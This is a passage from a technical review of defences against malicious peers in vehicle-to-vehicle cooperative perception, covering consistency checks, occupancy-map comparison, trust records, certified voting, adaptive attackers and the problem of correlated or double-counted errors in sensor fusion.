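The newer method, PRBI, uses the agreement score from the table of examples above. If nine of ten boxes in one frame match nine of ten in the next, the score is 9/11, or 0.82. In simulation, frames without an attack scored about 0.8, and attacked frames rarely scored above 0.3. PRBI starts looking for attackers when the score falls below 0.35.

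It then splits all the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups. It fuses each group's features separately and compares both results with the reference. Every vehicle in a group that passes gets a pass on its record.

The share of passes indicates the number of attackers. With n vehicles there are 2ⁿ ways to choose a group, counting the empty one. If k vehicles are malicious, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of those groups contain no attacker, which is a share of 2⁻ᵏ. If h is the share of checks passed, the estimate is

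k ≈ log₂(1/h).

A pass rate of one quarter therefore suggests two attackers, and one eighth suggests three.

PRBI groups vehicles by how suspicious they are, not at random. It rounds down its estimate of the number of attackers and puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other. If the estimate is too low, at least one attacker remains among the rest and both groups fail, which lowers h and raises the estimate. If the estimate is high enough and the ranking is right, the second group passes and the estimate falls. This feedback makes the estimate settle around the true number. The paper proves that rounding to the nearest whole number would make the estimate settle half an attacker too low.

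PRBI also uses Bayes' rule to calculate, from each vehicle's record, the probability that it is honest. A vehicle that has never been in a passing group gets a probability of zero. Once the estimated number of malicious vehicles is stable and equals the number of vehicles with a probability of zero, PRBI excludes those vehicles and stops checking.

With five vehicles, the number of extra checks per frame averaged about 2.5, rising from 2.0 with one attacker to 2.9 with four. When the first attacked frame left attackers in both groups, PRBI had to keep splitting the groups and needed up to eight checks. It identified every attacker, but with two attackers it also excluded 6% of the honest vehicles because it stopped too early.

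According to the abstract, PRBI restored precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. The detailed results show that these figures are actually the share of the lost precision that PRBI recovered. With V2VNet and two attackers among five vehicles, PGD lowered AP@0.5 from 80.7 to 17.0, and PRBI raised it to 68.9, recovering 81% of the loss and reaching 85% of the original score. A vehicle perceiving alone scored 56.4, so the defended group kept about half the benefit of sharing.

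### What PRBI assumes

PRBI accepts the first frame as correct without checking it, but a malicious peer may attack from the first frame it shares with a car. If the first result contains false boxes and the attacker keeps repeating them, results from honest groups will disagree with that reference. The ego car could use its own detections as the first reference, but it would then have to trust its own sensor again.

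PRBI also works only if the set of attackers stays the same, because it stops checking once it has classified the peers. A peer that turns malicious later remains in the group, and a wrongly excluded peer stays out. In tests, PRBI caught all attackers that paused for a few frames, but the researchers did not test a changing set of attackers.

In a larger group, vehicles may join or leave before PRBI finishes. With five vehicles, it took two to four frames on average to reach a decision, but in the convergence tests with 20 vehicles, the estimate took up to 500 frames to settle, or 50 seconds at ten frames per second.

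PRBI also relies on attacks causing large changes. The paper argues that an attack does little damage if successive frames remain similar. But if the reference contains ten objects and an attacker erases one pedestrian, the score is still 0.9, and the incomplete result can then become the reference for the next frame.

Using the previous frame partly answers the central objection. If a peer reported a pedestrian behind the van a moment ago, that pedestrian is already in the reference, so reporting them again counts as agreement. A new, well-placed peer can still fail the check. For example, if it raises the number of detected objects from six to twenty, the score falls to 0.3. An honest group can also fail if the reference contains many objects that only vehicles in the other group can see.

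### Missed attacks and discarded help

A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also removes more honest peers, and the number of honest peers removed per attacker caught rises as attackers become rarer. Suppose one peer in a thousand is malicious and a detector catches it every time. At MADE's permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would also flag about 50 honest peers. At the 0.09% measured for CP-Guard+, it would flag about one. Most of the experiments made at least a fifth of the peers malicious, which hides this problem.

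Tao and colleagues set GCP's allowed false discovery rate at 36%, meaning that up to 36% of its accusations could be wrong on average. With this setting, GCP caught every attack in 389 samples from one scene. But when no attacker is present, every accusation is wrong, so the same limit would allow GCP to discard at least one honest peer in up to 36% of frames.

Without an attacker, GCP lowered AP@0.5 from 80.5 to 78.4, a smaller loss than that limit might suggest. Given this loss, GCP improves AP@0.5 overall only if attacks like the PGD one occur in more than about 5% of frames, or about 9% for the blind-area attack. Average precision also doesn't show how much a single discarded report could matter.

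Attackers can also trick the defence into excluding honest vehicles. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes attacks that create a disagreement which the defence wrongly attributes to an honest vehicle. The defence then discards that vehicle's view of the road.

A system can also reduce a suspicious peer's influence instead of excluding it. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* describes a recent method that learns how consistent each pair of agents' observations are and gives less weight to those that conflict. This might preserve some useful information that exclusion would discard, but it might also let part of a false report through.

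Another option is to check whether a peer could have seen the object. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tracks each object separately and counts a peer's missing box as evidence against an object only if the peer has declared that location visible. In the example with the van, the ego car's failure to detect the pedestrian would not count against the oncoming car's report, but a third car's failure would if it had a clear view of the spot.

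This addresses the objection more directly than a score for the whole scene does, but it depends on agents truthfully reporting which areas they can see. It also needs at least two agents that can see the same place.

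## Checking peers against physical evidence and past behaviour

The agreement checks in the previous section mostly compare a neural network's output with and without a peer's data. LiDAR provides more direct evidence. If a laser pulse reached the road surface, nothing solid blocked its path, so that patch of road was free. Several cars can pool this evidence and check reported objects against it.

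### Comparing maps of free and occupied ground

Zhang and colleagues proposed such a defence, collaborative anomaly detection (CAD), in their 2023 work on fabricated data. Each car turns its own LiDAR sweep into an occupancy map, which labels every patch of ground as free, occupied or unknown. The car discards points off the road and points on the road surface, groups the rest into clusters, and marks the outline of each cluster as occupied. It then divides its surroundings into narrow sectors and labels the ground in each as free up to the nearest cluster. Ground behind that cluster, or more than 50 metres away, is unknown. The mapping doesn't use the shared detection network, so a falsified feature map cannot change an honest car's occupancy map.

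The cars broadcast their maps, at about 10 kB each, with an estimate of how each obstacle is moving. The ego car uses these estimates to align all the maps to the time of its latest sweep. It then looks for ground that one car labels free and another labels occupied, and raises an alert for any it finds. On the merged map, it marks this ground as unknown unless its own sensors cover the spot, in which case it keeps its own label.

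Finally, the ego car compares the merged map with the boxes from fusion. If Y is the area inside the boxes, F the free ground and O the occupied ground, the suspicious areas are

A box on free ground (Y ∩ F) may be an invented object, and an obstacle without a box (O − Y) may be a removed object.

An alarm follows if a suspicious area is larger than a set threshold.

Suppose the oncoming car is malicious and reports a nonexistent car behind the parked van, while an honest third car has a clear view of that spot. The grid has four cells.

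| Cell | Ego car | Third car | Malicious peer | Merged map | Box after fusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road ahead | Free | Free | Free | Free | None | Consistent |
| Parked van | Occupied | Occupied | Occupied | Occupied | Van | Consistent |
| Behind the van | Unknown | Free | Free | Free | Invented car | Alarm |
| Side street | Unknown | Unknown | Occupied | Occupied | Real car | Consistent |

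The malicious peer could label the cell behind the van as occupied to match its lie. The cell would then become unknown on the merged map, and the box would pass the final comparison. But the peer's label would contradict the third car's and trigger the earlier alert. The ego car would not know which car was lying. A majority vote might identify the liar, but only if honest cars outnumber malicious ones.

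CAD can only check a disputed place that at least one honest car can see. In the last row, only the malicious peer can see into the side street, so an invented car there would pass as easily as the real one. CAD avoids the main weakness of agreement checks, which is penalising a peer for reporting something new, but it cannot confirm such a report either. In the simulated tests, which had three to five connected cars, the honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the ground within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower on roads with few connected cars.

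### How many attacks the maps exposed

The paper's headline figures for CAD are a 91.5% detection rate and a false-positive rate below 3%. In the detailed results, CAD detected 81 to 84% of the team's own targeted attacks. The false-positive rate was between 2.0 and 2.7% for most of these attacks, but 5.6% when the attacker removed vehicles from shared raw points. CAD detected every case of the cruder 2021 attack, which fills the scene with false boxes.

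The false alarm rate was higher for pedestrians, at about 14%. A pedestrian covers so little ground that an ordinary error in an occupancy map can be as large as the contradiction CAD is designed to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also ran CAD on their recordings of three real cars at the MCity test site. When the attacker hid a car approaching from behind, the victim's own LiDAR still registered an obstacle there, and CAD gave a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. In the other scenarios, the warning came at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. At 50 km/h, a car covers 21 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard, so that much warning could be enough to avoid a stationary obstacle. The whole check took 92 milliseconds on an in-vehicle computer.

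### Trust as a running count

CAD checks each moment separately, but a receiver can also keep a record of how often each peer has been right. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) stores this record as a Beta distribution, a curve over trust levels from 0 to 1. Its shape depends on two numbers, α, which grows with each agreement, and β, which grows with each conflict. The average trust is α / (α + β).

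A new peer might start at (1, 1), where the average is 0.5 and every level of trust is equally likely. After eight agreements and two conflicts, the record is (9, 3) and the average is 9/12, or 0.75. The standard deviation, which measures the remaining uncertainty, falls from 0.29 to 0.12. After 80 agreements and 20 conflicts, the average would be similar (0.79), but the standard deviation would be only 0.04.

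In MATE, a central computer, such as one run by a city, collects the agents' detections. It scores an agent only on places the agent should be able to see, which each agent works out by tracing its laser pulses. The computer keeps a trust record for every object as well as every agent, because it does not know for certain which objects are real. Each comparison changes the agent's record by

α ← α + cv and β ← β + wc(1 − v).

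If the agent reports an object, v is the trust in that object. If it fails to report an object it should see, v is 1 minus that trust. The confidence c is higher when the object's record is less uncertain. The weight w is above 1 for clear conflicts, so that trust in an agent falls faster than it rises. If each conflict in the example counted three times, the record would be (9, 7) and the average 0.56. Trust in the object, in turn, rises when trusted agents report it and falls when trusted agents that should see it do not.

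Records also fade towards their starting values. If half the evidence in the example fades, (9, 3) becomes (5, 2). An earlier scheme, *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), similarly fades trust because an agent's sensor may have deteriorated since it last proved reliable.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at simulated intersections with four agents. When one agent reported invented objects, MATE removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack added. With two malicious agents, it removed 76%. The two agents' false objects moved at random, so the agents probably did little to confirm each other's reports. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that coordinated attackers would be harder to identify, and that the method does not work where too few agents can see the same objects.

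### Newcomers and changed identities

Hallyburton and Pajic suggest starting a new agent with a very uncertain record, so that it has little influence until it proves reliable. But most peers a car meets on the road are new to it. Two cars passing in opposite directions, each at 50 km/h, are within 70 metres of each other for about five seconds. At ten messages a second, that allows 50 comparisons, but 50 sightings of the same parked van provide little more evidence about a peer than one. The 2019 scheme makes a related correction by treating repeated successes among the same group of agents as partly dependent.

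A trust record also lasts only as long as the receiver can link it to the same peer. V2X cars regularly switch certificates, and if the receiver cannot link the new one to the old, a peer with a record of (2, 18), or 0.10, returns to 0.5. Starting everyone at (1, 9) would prevent a peer from improving its score this way, but an honest newcomer would then need eight agreements to reach 0.5. An honest car would also lose its good record at every switch. An authority that can link the certificates could carry records over, but this would reduce privacy somewhat. These consequences follow from how the records work, and Hallyburton and Pajic did not test changes of identity.

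### Peers that behave well until it matters

A malicious peer can earn trust by reporting accurately and then lie about a single object. Fading limits how much trust the peer can build up beforehand, but the peer can keep earning trust during the attack. If it reports 19 real objects and one invented object in every frame, each frame adds 19 agreements and one conflict. After ten frames, its record has gone from (1, 1) to (191, 11), a score of about 0.95, and further frames will barely change it.

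*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* addresses this with SABER, a system that keeps a separate record of a peer's reports about each suspicious object. In the example, the record for the invented object would be (1, 11), or 0.08. SABER caps its trust in a peer at the peer's lowest record, so accurate reports about other objects cannot offset the false one.

Honest detectors also make mistakes, but most are brief, so SABER opens a separate record only when a peer keeps contradicting the other agents about a nearby object. It evaluates the object using only the other agents' reports, so a peer cannot confirm its own claim.

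The table compares the two systems on OPV2V when one car added or removed a single box in its messages. The car behaved honestly for ten frames, then attacked for ten. The figures are the percentage of malicious agents and the percentage of honest agents flagged at the end.

| System | Removed object: malicious | Removed object: honest | Invented object: malicious | Invented object: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
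| MATE | 97.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| MATE, conflicts weighted four times as heavily | 99.8 | 31.0 | 35.6 | 32.0 |
| SABER | 90.3 | 3.5 | 100 | 5.6 |

MATE barely distinguished malicious from honest agents when attackers invented objects. A heavier penalty caught more attackers but flagged almost as large a share of honest agents. SABER had to ignore the peer's own reports to detect invented objects. Including them reduced detection from 100% to zero at the same trust threshold.

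Ten frames last only a second in this dataset, so the test provides little evidence about a peer that behaves well for a whole journey. SABER may also miss attacks of one or two frames, and an attacker can spread its conflicts over several records by switching targets. If only one honest agent can see the disputed place, its report and the attacker's may cancel out.

### Voting over subsets of messages

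Trust records may take many frames to change. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) instead presents a method that limits how much false messages can affect each decision, without identifying who sent them. It applies to agents with a learned policy, a network that chooses actions from observations and messages.

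During training, the policy receives only a few randomly chosen messages at a time. In use, the agent runs the policy on every possible subset of that size. It then takes the most common output when choosing between separate actions, such as turning left or right, and the median output for a continuous quantity, such as acceleration.

With nine agents, each receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs. If two messages are malicious, the remaining six form 15 clean pairs, and the other 13 pairs contain at least one malicious message. Any action with 14 or more votes therefore has a vote from at least one clean pair. The median is also safe from extreme values because most pairs are clean.

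The resulting certificates hold for any content the attacker puts in its messages, but they limit how many messages it controls. The basic assumption is that fewer than half are malicious. For subsets of k messages out of M, with C malicious, the certificate for continuous actions also requires

(number of subsets of k from M − C messages) > ½ × (number of subsets of k from M messages).

If an agent receives eight messages and uses them in pairs, this allows two malicious messages but not three. Using one message at a time would allow three, but the agent could no longer combine information from different peers. For discrete actions, the certificate applies only when the winning action gets more votes than the number of subsets containing a false message, which is 13 when two of the eight messages are malicious.

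For discrete actions, the certificates guarantee only that the agent chooses an action that a clean subset supports, which may not be the best one. If only one of eight peers can see a pedestrian behind a van, that peer appears in seven of the 28 pairs. Even if all seven vote to brake, the other 21 can vote to drive on. The certificate still holds in that case, even though the car does not brake and no peer has lied.

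For continuous actions, the result lies within the range that clean subsets suggest. Sun and colleagues give the example of driving at 45 mph when those subsets suggest 40 and 50. For steering, however, a value within that range can be unsafe. Suppose seven clean pairs suggest passing an obstacle on the left, eight suggest passing on the right, and the 13 pairs that aren't clean suggest going straight. The median action is then to drive straight into the obstacle.

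In simulated games with nine or ten agents, the method performed about as well with one or two attackers as with none. With three attackers, a case the certificate doesn't cover, it still did better than undefended agents. Adversarial training gave no clear protection against attackers that could replace whole messages.

Sun and colleagues also describe a filter by Mitchell and colleagues that estimates the probability that each partner is truthful. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from related known values and estimates the prediction's uncertainty. In a simplified example, the receiver predicts that a peer will report 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and starts out 90% sure that the peer is truthful. A false report is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 20 units wide. A report of 13 lowers the probability of truthfulness to 44%, while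 a report of 11 raises it to 98%, so a small lie can make the peer look more reliable. The filter has no certificate guaranteeing safety against a given number of attackers.

### Attackers that know the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks can fail once an attacker adapts to it. Zhang and colleagues showed this in 2023 with CARLO, an earlier defence that flags bounding boxes through which too many laser pulses pass. CARLO detected 77.7% of fake objects in shared point clouds. When the attacker limited how many pulses passed through solid surfaces, detection fell to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 3.9% to 14.7%, while the attack's success rate dropped by only 5.6%. When the attacker avoided such pulses completely, CARLO did little better than chance, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

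They applied the same standard to CAD by letting the attacker falsify its occupancy map. They also considered an attacker that creates conflicts to make as much of the merged map as possible unknown. The ego car would then have to rely on its own map. When cars shared raw points or features, checking against that map exposed 70 to 72% of invented vehicles and other false boxes, compared with 80 to 81% for the merged map. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that an attacker adapted to CAD cut its success against invented objects from 83.5% to 32.0%.

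CAD also has difficulty detecting the half-metre shifts that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2026. Moving a 4.5-metre-long car sideways by half a metre puts 2.25 square metres of its bounding box on free ground, but it takes about 2.7 square metres to trigger an alarm. CAD detected only 4.6% of shifts smaller than half a metre.

### Checking one object at a time

In May 2026, the same team proposed PoseGuard to catch these shifts. It first selects the objects whose predicted paths come close to the ego car's planned route. For each one, it compares the box from fusion with the box from the ego car's sensors alone. If the boxes match, it accepts the object. Otherwise, it cuts out the part of each agent's feature map inside the box and measures how much these parts differ. It flags the object if they differ more than they do in 95% of honest cases.

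The attack changes so few locations on the map that its effect almost disappears in a comparison of whole maps. Within the box, the difference was three to nine times its normal size. For shifts of up to half a metre per frame, PoseGuard detected 58 to 84% of attacks on simulated data and about half on real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These figures cover only the final comparison, because the researchers assumed that the earlier steps had selected the right object.

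PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that attackers use to outweigh honest cars' features. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether it scales features before comparing them. The method, as described, scales all the pieces to the same overall size, which would hide a uniform amplification, but the results refer to a comparison of raw features.

An attacker can also use a simpler attack that omits both the amplification and a small network that refines the false features. The table shows the results for single frames with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack succeeded if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the attacker's intended position.

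| Network and data | Full attack: success | Full attack: detected | Simpler attack: success | Simpler attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, OPV2V | 75.0% | 96.0% | 41.7% | 9.3% |
| V2VNet, OPV2V | 94.0% | 99.3% | 67.7% | 15.0% |
| CoBEVT, OPV2V | 93.3% | 98.0% | 62.0% | 10.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 76.0% | 80.5% | 58.0% | 9.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which attackers who avoid detection cannot shift objects reliably. The table suggests that the trade-off often favours the attacker. If success and detection are independent, about 15% of full attacks on V2X-Real would succeed undetected, compared with 53% of the simpler ones.

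A test against adaptive attackers should therefore measure how often an attack succeeds undetected at a fixed false-alarm rate. The attacker should know the defence and its thresholds, and should optimise for both harm and concealment. It should also be free to falsify everything it sends, including occupancy maps and claims about what it can see, and to choose when and where to do so. Sun and colleagues came close to this by training an attacker to lower the victim's reward. A certificate reduces the need for such tests, but only for attacks within its assumptions.

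These checks should ultimately be judged by their effect on driving. PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 of its closed-loop runs, but the attacker amplified its features in every run, so the runs do not show whether a simpler attack without amplification could go undetected and make a car brake.

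## Shared errors and double counting

Agreement checks and trust records both treat a report as more credible when several peers support it. This is reasonable only if the peers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Even honest peers can make errors that have the same cause, or pass on a single observation so that it looks like several.

### What five agreeing agents are worth

Suppose n agents estimate the position of the same car. Each estimate has an error variance of s², and c is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of cs², so

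Var(mean) = [ns² + n(n − 1)cs²] / n² = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)c].

If five agents make independent errors, each with variance s², the average of their estimates has variance 0.2s². If the correlation c between any two agents' errors is 0.5, the variance is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)s² = 0.6s², about the same as with 1.7 independent agents. Adding more agents barely helps, because the variance can never fall below cs², and even with a hundred agents it would be 0.505s². If each agent's standard deviation is 0.5 metres, averaging five correlated agents reduces it to 0.39 metres, but an ego car that assumes independence would calculate 0.22 metres.

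Voting also helps less when agents share errors. Suppose three agents vote on whether a patch of road is free, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7% of cases and all three in 0.1%, so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are always wrong together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single agent.

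### Where shared errors come from

Vehicles that run the same network share its blind spots. If the training data included no overturned lorries, the network may miss one from every angle, and a faulty software update can reach a whole fleet overnight. Checking whether vehicles agree would not reveal these shared errors, and might even flag a peer whose different network did detect the lorry.

Perception systems developed separately can still make correlated errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to classify small images, such as handwritten characters, and varied the training data, architecture and starting weights. Even the most different networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Showing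 the networks different views of three-dimensional digits worked better, though the errors were still not independent. Cars that see a scene from different viewpoints may benefit in the same way, but detecting traffic is a very different task from recognising digits.

Gottschalk and colleagues were mainly interested in safety testing. If two detectors each fail once in 1,000 cases, independently, both fail together once in a million. Testers would then only have to demonstrate the much easier rate of one in 1,000 for each detector. In general, if each fails with probability p, both fail with probability

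p² + cp(1 − p).

If the two detectors' failures had a correlation of 0.60, both would fail in about one in 1,700 cases, 600 times as often as if their failures were independent. Even a correlation of 0.01 would make joint failures 11 times as frequent as under independence.

Weather can correlate the errors of completely different detectors. Suppose each of three agents misses a pedestrian 5% of the time in clear weather and 55% of the time in fog, and there is fog 10% of the time. Each agent's overall miss rate is then 10%. Even if the agents' errors are independent within each kind of weather, a majority vote misses the pedestrian 0.7% of the time in clear weather and 57% of the time in fog, where it is slightly worse than a single agent. The vote's overall miss rate is 6.4%.

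A shared map is another source of shared error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it alongside shared noise and shared prior estimates. If a map is shifted by half a metre, every car that uses it to locate itself may make the same position error. Their reports would still agree, so a method such as CoAlign, which corrects positions by comparing the agents' boxes, would not detect the error.

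Similar problems arise between the sensors of a single car. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), fusion methods often assume that sensors degrade independently. That assumption is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera while the radar keeps working, but it can fail when software freezes or delays the data before fusion, or when bad conditions combine with wear in a sensor. If several cars run the same software, a fault that freezes or delays data could affect them all.

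### The missing measurement

A limited search found no published measurement of how strongly the errors of collaborating detectors are correlated, so the 0.5 in the example above is only illustrative. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) describes measuring this dependence between agents as an open research problem.

Separate error statistics for each agent don't show whether the agents' errors are correlated. In one of Graf's examples, agent A's errors have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, while agent B's have variances of 1 and 9. Their errors along the first axis have a covariance of 1.8, which gives a correlation of 1.8 / √(4 × 1) = 0.9, even though the agents seem to complement each other because each is more accurate along the axis where the other is less accurate. Detecting this correlation requires recording both agents' position estimates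 at the same moments and comparing them with the true positions.

Researchers could make a first estimate of shared errors by running each agent's detector separately on existing multi-agent datasets and counting how often two agents both miss an object that both should be able to see. Comparing pairs that use the same network with pairs that use different ones would show how much sharing a network contributes to these misses.

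### When one observation arrives twice

Double counting can occur even if the agents' errors are independent. Suppose agent A detects a pedestrian and tells both B and C. B then sends C a report that incorporates A's detection, and C treats the two reports as independent evidence. The table shows the resulting variance when every original measurement has a variance of 1.

| What B sends to C | C's variance if it assumes independence | Correct variance |
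|---|---|---|
| A's report, repeated | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A's report merged with B's own measurement | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The values come from adding information, which is 1 divided by the variance. In the second row, A's report contributes 1 and B's merged report contributes 2, so C counts 3 and gets a variance of 1/3. But there were only two measurements, so the correct variance is 1/2.

If agents keep exchanging merged estimates, the error grows quickly. Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, describes two agents that start with the same estimate and take turns sending each other their current estimate. With each message, the claimed variance falls, first to 1/2 of the original, then to 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13, and eventually towards zero, although neither agent has made a new measurement. After ten messages, or one second at ten messages per second, a standard deviation of 1 metre would be reported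 as 8 centimetres.

Object reports sent between cars could cause the same problem. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data Can Improve*, point out that the sending car may have already fused data to produce an object it reports. The receiver therefore cannot assume that the report contains only the sender's own sensor measurements.

### Covariance intersection

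Covariance intersection merges two estimates without assuming that their errors are independent. If the estimates are x_A and x_B with covariances P_A and P_B, the result is

P⁻¹ = wP_A⁻¹ + (1 − w)P_B⁻¹,

x = P[wP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − w)P_B⁻¹x_B].

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the receiver usually chooses it to minimize the resulting uncertainty. Because the two weights, w and 1 − w, add up to 1, the method never adds the full information from both estimates. In Graf's example, two estimates each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would give a variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection gives 1, which is correct if one estimate is a copy of the other.

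If the estimates are independent, covariance intersection gives up precision. In Graf's example, its standard deviation is 41% larger than necessary. For the five agents above, it would give a variance of s², although the variance of their mean is 0.6s² even with a correlation of 0.5.

Covariance intersection works better when agents are accurate in different directions. Suppose A locates a car with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres along the road and 1 metre across it, and B does the reverse. With w = 0.5, the information in each direction is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 1 = 13, which gives a standard deviation of 0.28 metres both ways. Assuming independence would give 0.20. The merged estimate is much more accurate than each agent's own estimate in its weaker direction, even though the correlation is unknown. *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (2022) uses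 covariance intersection for received objects for this reason, although the method is more cautious than necessary when the reports are independent. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) uses it for drones because relayed information and shared starting assumptions can correlate their estimates.

The guarantee of covariance intersection depends on each sender reporting its uncertainty accurately. If two cars use a map that is shifted by a metre but both report an accuracy of 0.2 metres, the fused estimate will also be overconfident. The guarantee also applies only after the receiver has worked out which reports describe the same object.

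Mohammadisarab and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway where half the vehicles were connected and an average of 3.4 of them reported each object. With large sensor errors, sharing reports raised the proportion of nearby vehicles located to within 5 metres from 50% to about 75%. But inaccurate reports of the same vehicle sometimes failed to match, which left an extra "ghost" vehicle in the merged list. The receiver then counts the vehicle itself twice, and a cautious estimate of its position does not help. The errors added to the simulation came from individual sensors and satellite positions, not from a common fault such as a wrong map, so the test provides little evidence of how the method copes with shared errors.

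### Restricting or labelling relayed information

The simplest way to prevent double counting is to forbid relaying. In Abdel Madjid and colleagues' forecast-sharing system, each vehicle broadcasts only its own forecasts, never those it has merged with other vehicles' data. Messages travel only one hop, so vehicle B can use vehicle A's forecast but cannot pass it on to vehicle C. But if C is out of A's radio range, it never receives A's forecasts, even if B could have relayed them.

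*Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests a less strict alternative, in which agents exchange the differences between their new measurements and the ones they expected. These differences are closer to independent than complete estimates, which contain everything an agent has learned.

Labels can allow relaying without double counting. If C knows which information A's and B's reports have in common, it can subtract it once:

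P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹ − P_common⁻¹.

For the second row of the table, this gives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the variance is 0.5, which is correct. To do this, C needs a record of what went into each report, and the record grows with every merge.

Split covariance intersection, which Li also describes, requires less detail. Each sender divides its variance into a part d that may be correlated with other reports and a part i that is independent. The receiver enlarges only the correlated parts, then merges the results as if they were independent:

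P₁ = d₁/w + i₁, P₂ = d₂/(1 − w) + i₂, P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹.

Suppose two reports each have a variance of 1, split evenly into d = 0.5 and i = 0.5. With w = 0.5, both enlarged variances are 1.5, and the merged variance is 0.75. The formula for the mean also gives 0.75 when the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, so at that correlation split covariance intersection neither overstates nor understates the variance. If a sender wrongly labels relayed information as independent, the merged estimate is overconfident again.

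A receiver can also test whether the uncertainty it reports is realistic. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends comparing squared errors with the variances the system reports. For a single coordinate, the ratio averages 1 if the reported variances are accurate. A car that treats its five peers as independent when their correlation is 0.5 would report a variance of 0.2s² when the actual variance is 0.6s², so the ratio would average 3. The check requires true positions or fresh measurements that do not share the same error.

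### Why merged features hide their origin

Both the labels and covariance intersection rely on separate estimates with stated uncertainties. Learned feature fusion usually provides neither. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *UECP*, merge features with a formula typical of such systems:

F_merged = F_ego + β · φ(Σₙ λₙFₙ).

Here λₙ is agent n's weight in a cell, φ is a small network, and β controls how much the merged information changes the ego agent's own features. Suppose two agents each have a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is 0.4 if their features are 0.8 and 0, and also if both features are 0.4. The decoder therefore receives the same sum whether one agent saw something clearly or two saw it faintly.

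Repeated rounds of messages, as in V2VNet, make the evidence even harder to trace because the same observation can return through different peers. A list of contributing agents would not show how much each one contributed to a particular bounding box.

An ego agent can measure a peer's influence by running the detector again without that peer's data, as BEVCooper does when choosing partners. This can be misleading when evidence is duplicated. If B repeats A's report, removing either one may change almost nothing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would make the detector miss the pedestrian. To detect this, the ego agent would have to test groups of peers, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional peer.

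### Whether stated confidence remains accurate

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the boxes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Fused scores can be miscalibrated even if every agent's detector is well calibrated. Suppose two reports each make it 80% likely that an object exists, starting from even odds. If the reports are independent, the combined probability is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.94. If the second report repeats the first, the probability should stay at 0.8.

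Yang and colleagues see a related problem in systems that weight features by confidence scores. These scores come from the detector itself, so a confident false detection receives a high weight and can become stronger in the merged map. Their system, UECP, instead trains a network to predict uncertainty from the density of LiDAR points. A cell with many points gets a low uncertainty U, whether or not it contains an object, and each agent's weight is roughly proportional to 1 − U. A clear view of empty road can therefore count as evidence against a false detection, while selection by confidence tends to leave such views out.

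The table shows AP@0.7 on the real DAIR-V2X recordings with each kind of map.

| System | Confidence map | Uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|
| Where2comm | 48.9 | 54.7 |
| HEAL | 55.6 | 58.9 |
| UECP | 56.5 | 61.1 |

The improvement in all three systems is good evidence that point density is useful for weighting. The improvement does not show that UECP's final confidence scores are accurate, because the main results include only AP, which uses the scores only to rank the boxes. Halving every score, so that 0.8 became 0.4, would not change AP.

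Point density also does not reveal shared errors. If every car gets many laser returns from an overturned lorry but runs a network that cannot recognise one, the uncertainty will be low and the lorry will still be missing. Point density does not prevent double counting either. If the ego car has an uncertainty of 0.9 and a peer has an uncertainty of 0.2, their weights are 0.11 and 0.89. If a second peer then sends a copy of the first peer's features, the ego car's weight falls to 0.06, although there is no new evidence.

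Conformal prediction addresses calibration more directly. In its simplest form, a researcher measures the position errors of 99 detections and sorts them. If the 90th smallest is 0.8 metres, the next detection has at least a 90% chance of an error no larger than 0.8 metres, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Errors measured after fusion already include the effects of any shared errors and double counting in the recordings, so the researcher does not need to know the correlation.

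However, the 90% is an average over all conditions. If fog occurs 10% of the time, the average could combine 94% in clear weather with 54% in fog. The guarantee may also fail when the number of peers or their software changes. Yang and colleagues include conformal methods among those that can provide calibration, but note that such methods have seen little use in cooperative perception.

### How errors reach forecasts and driving decisions

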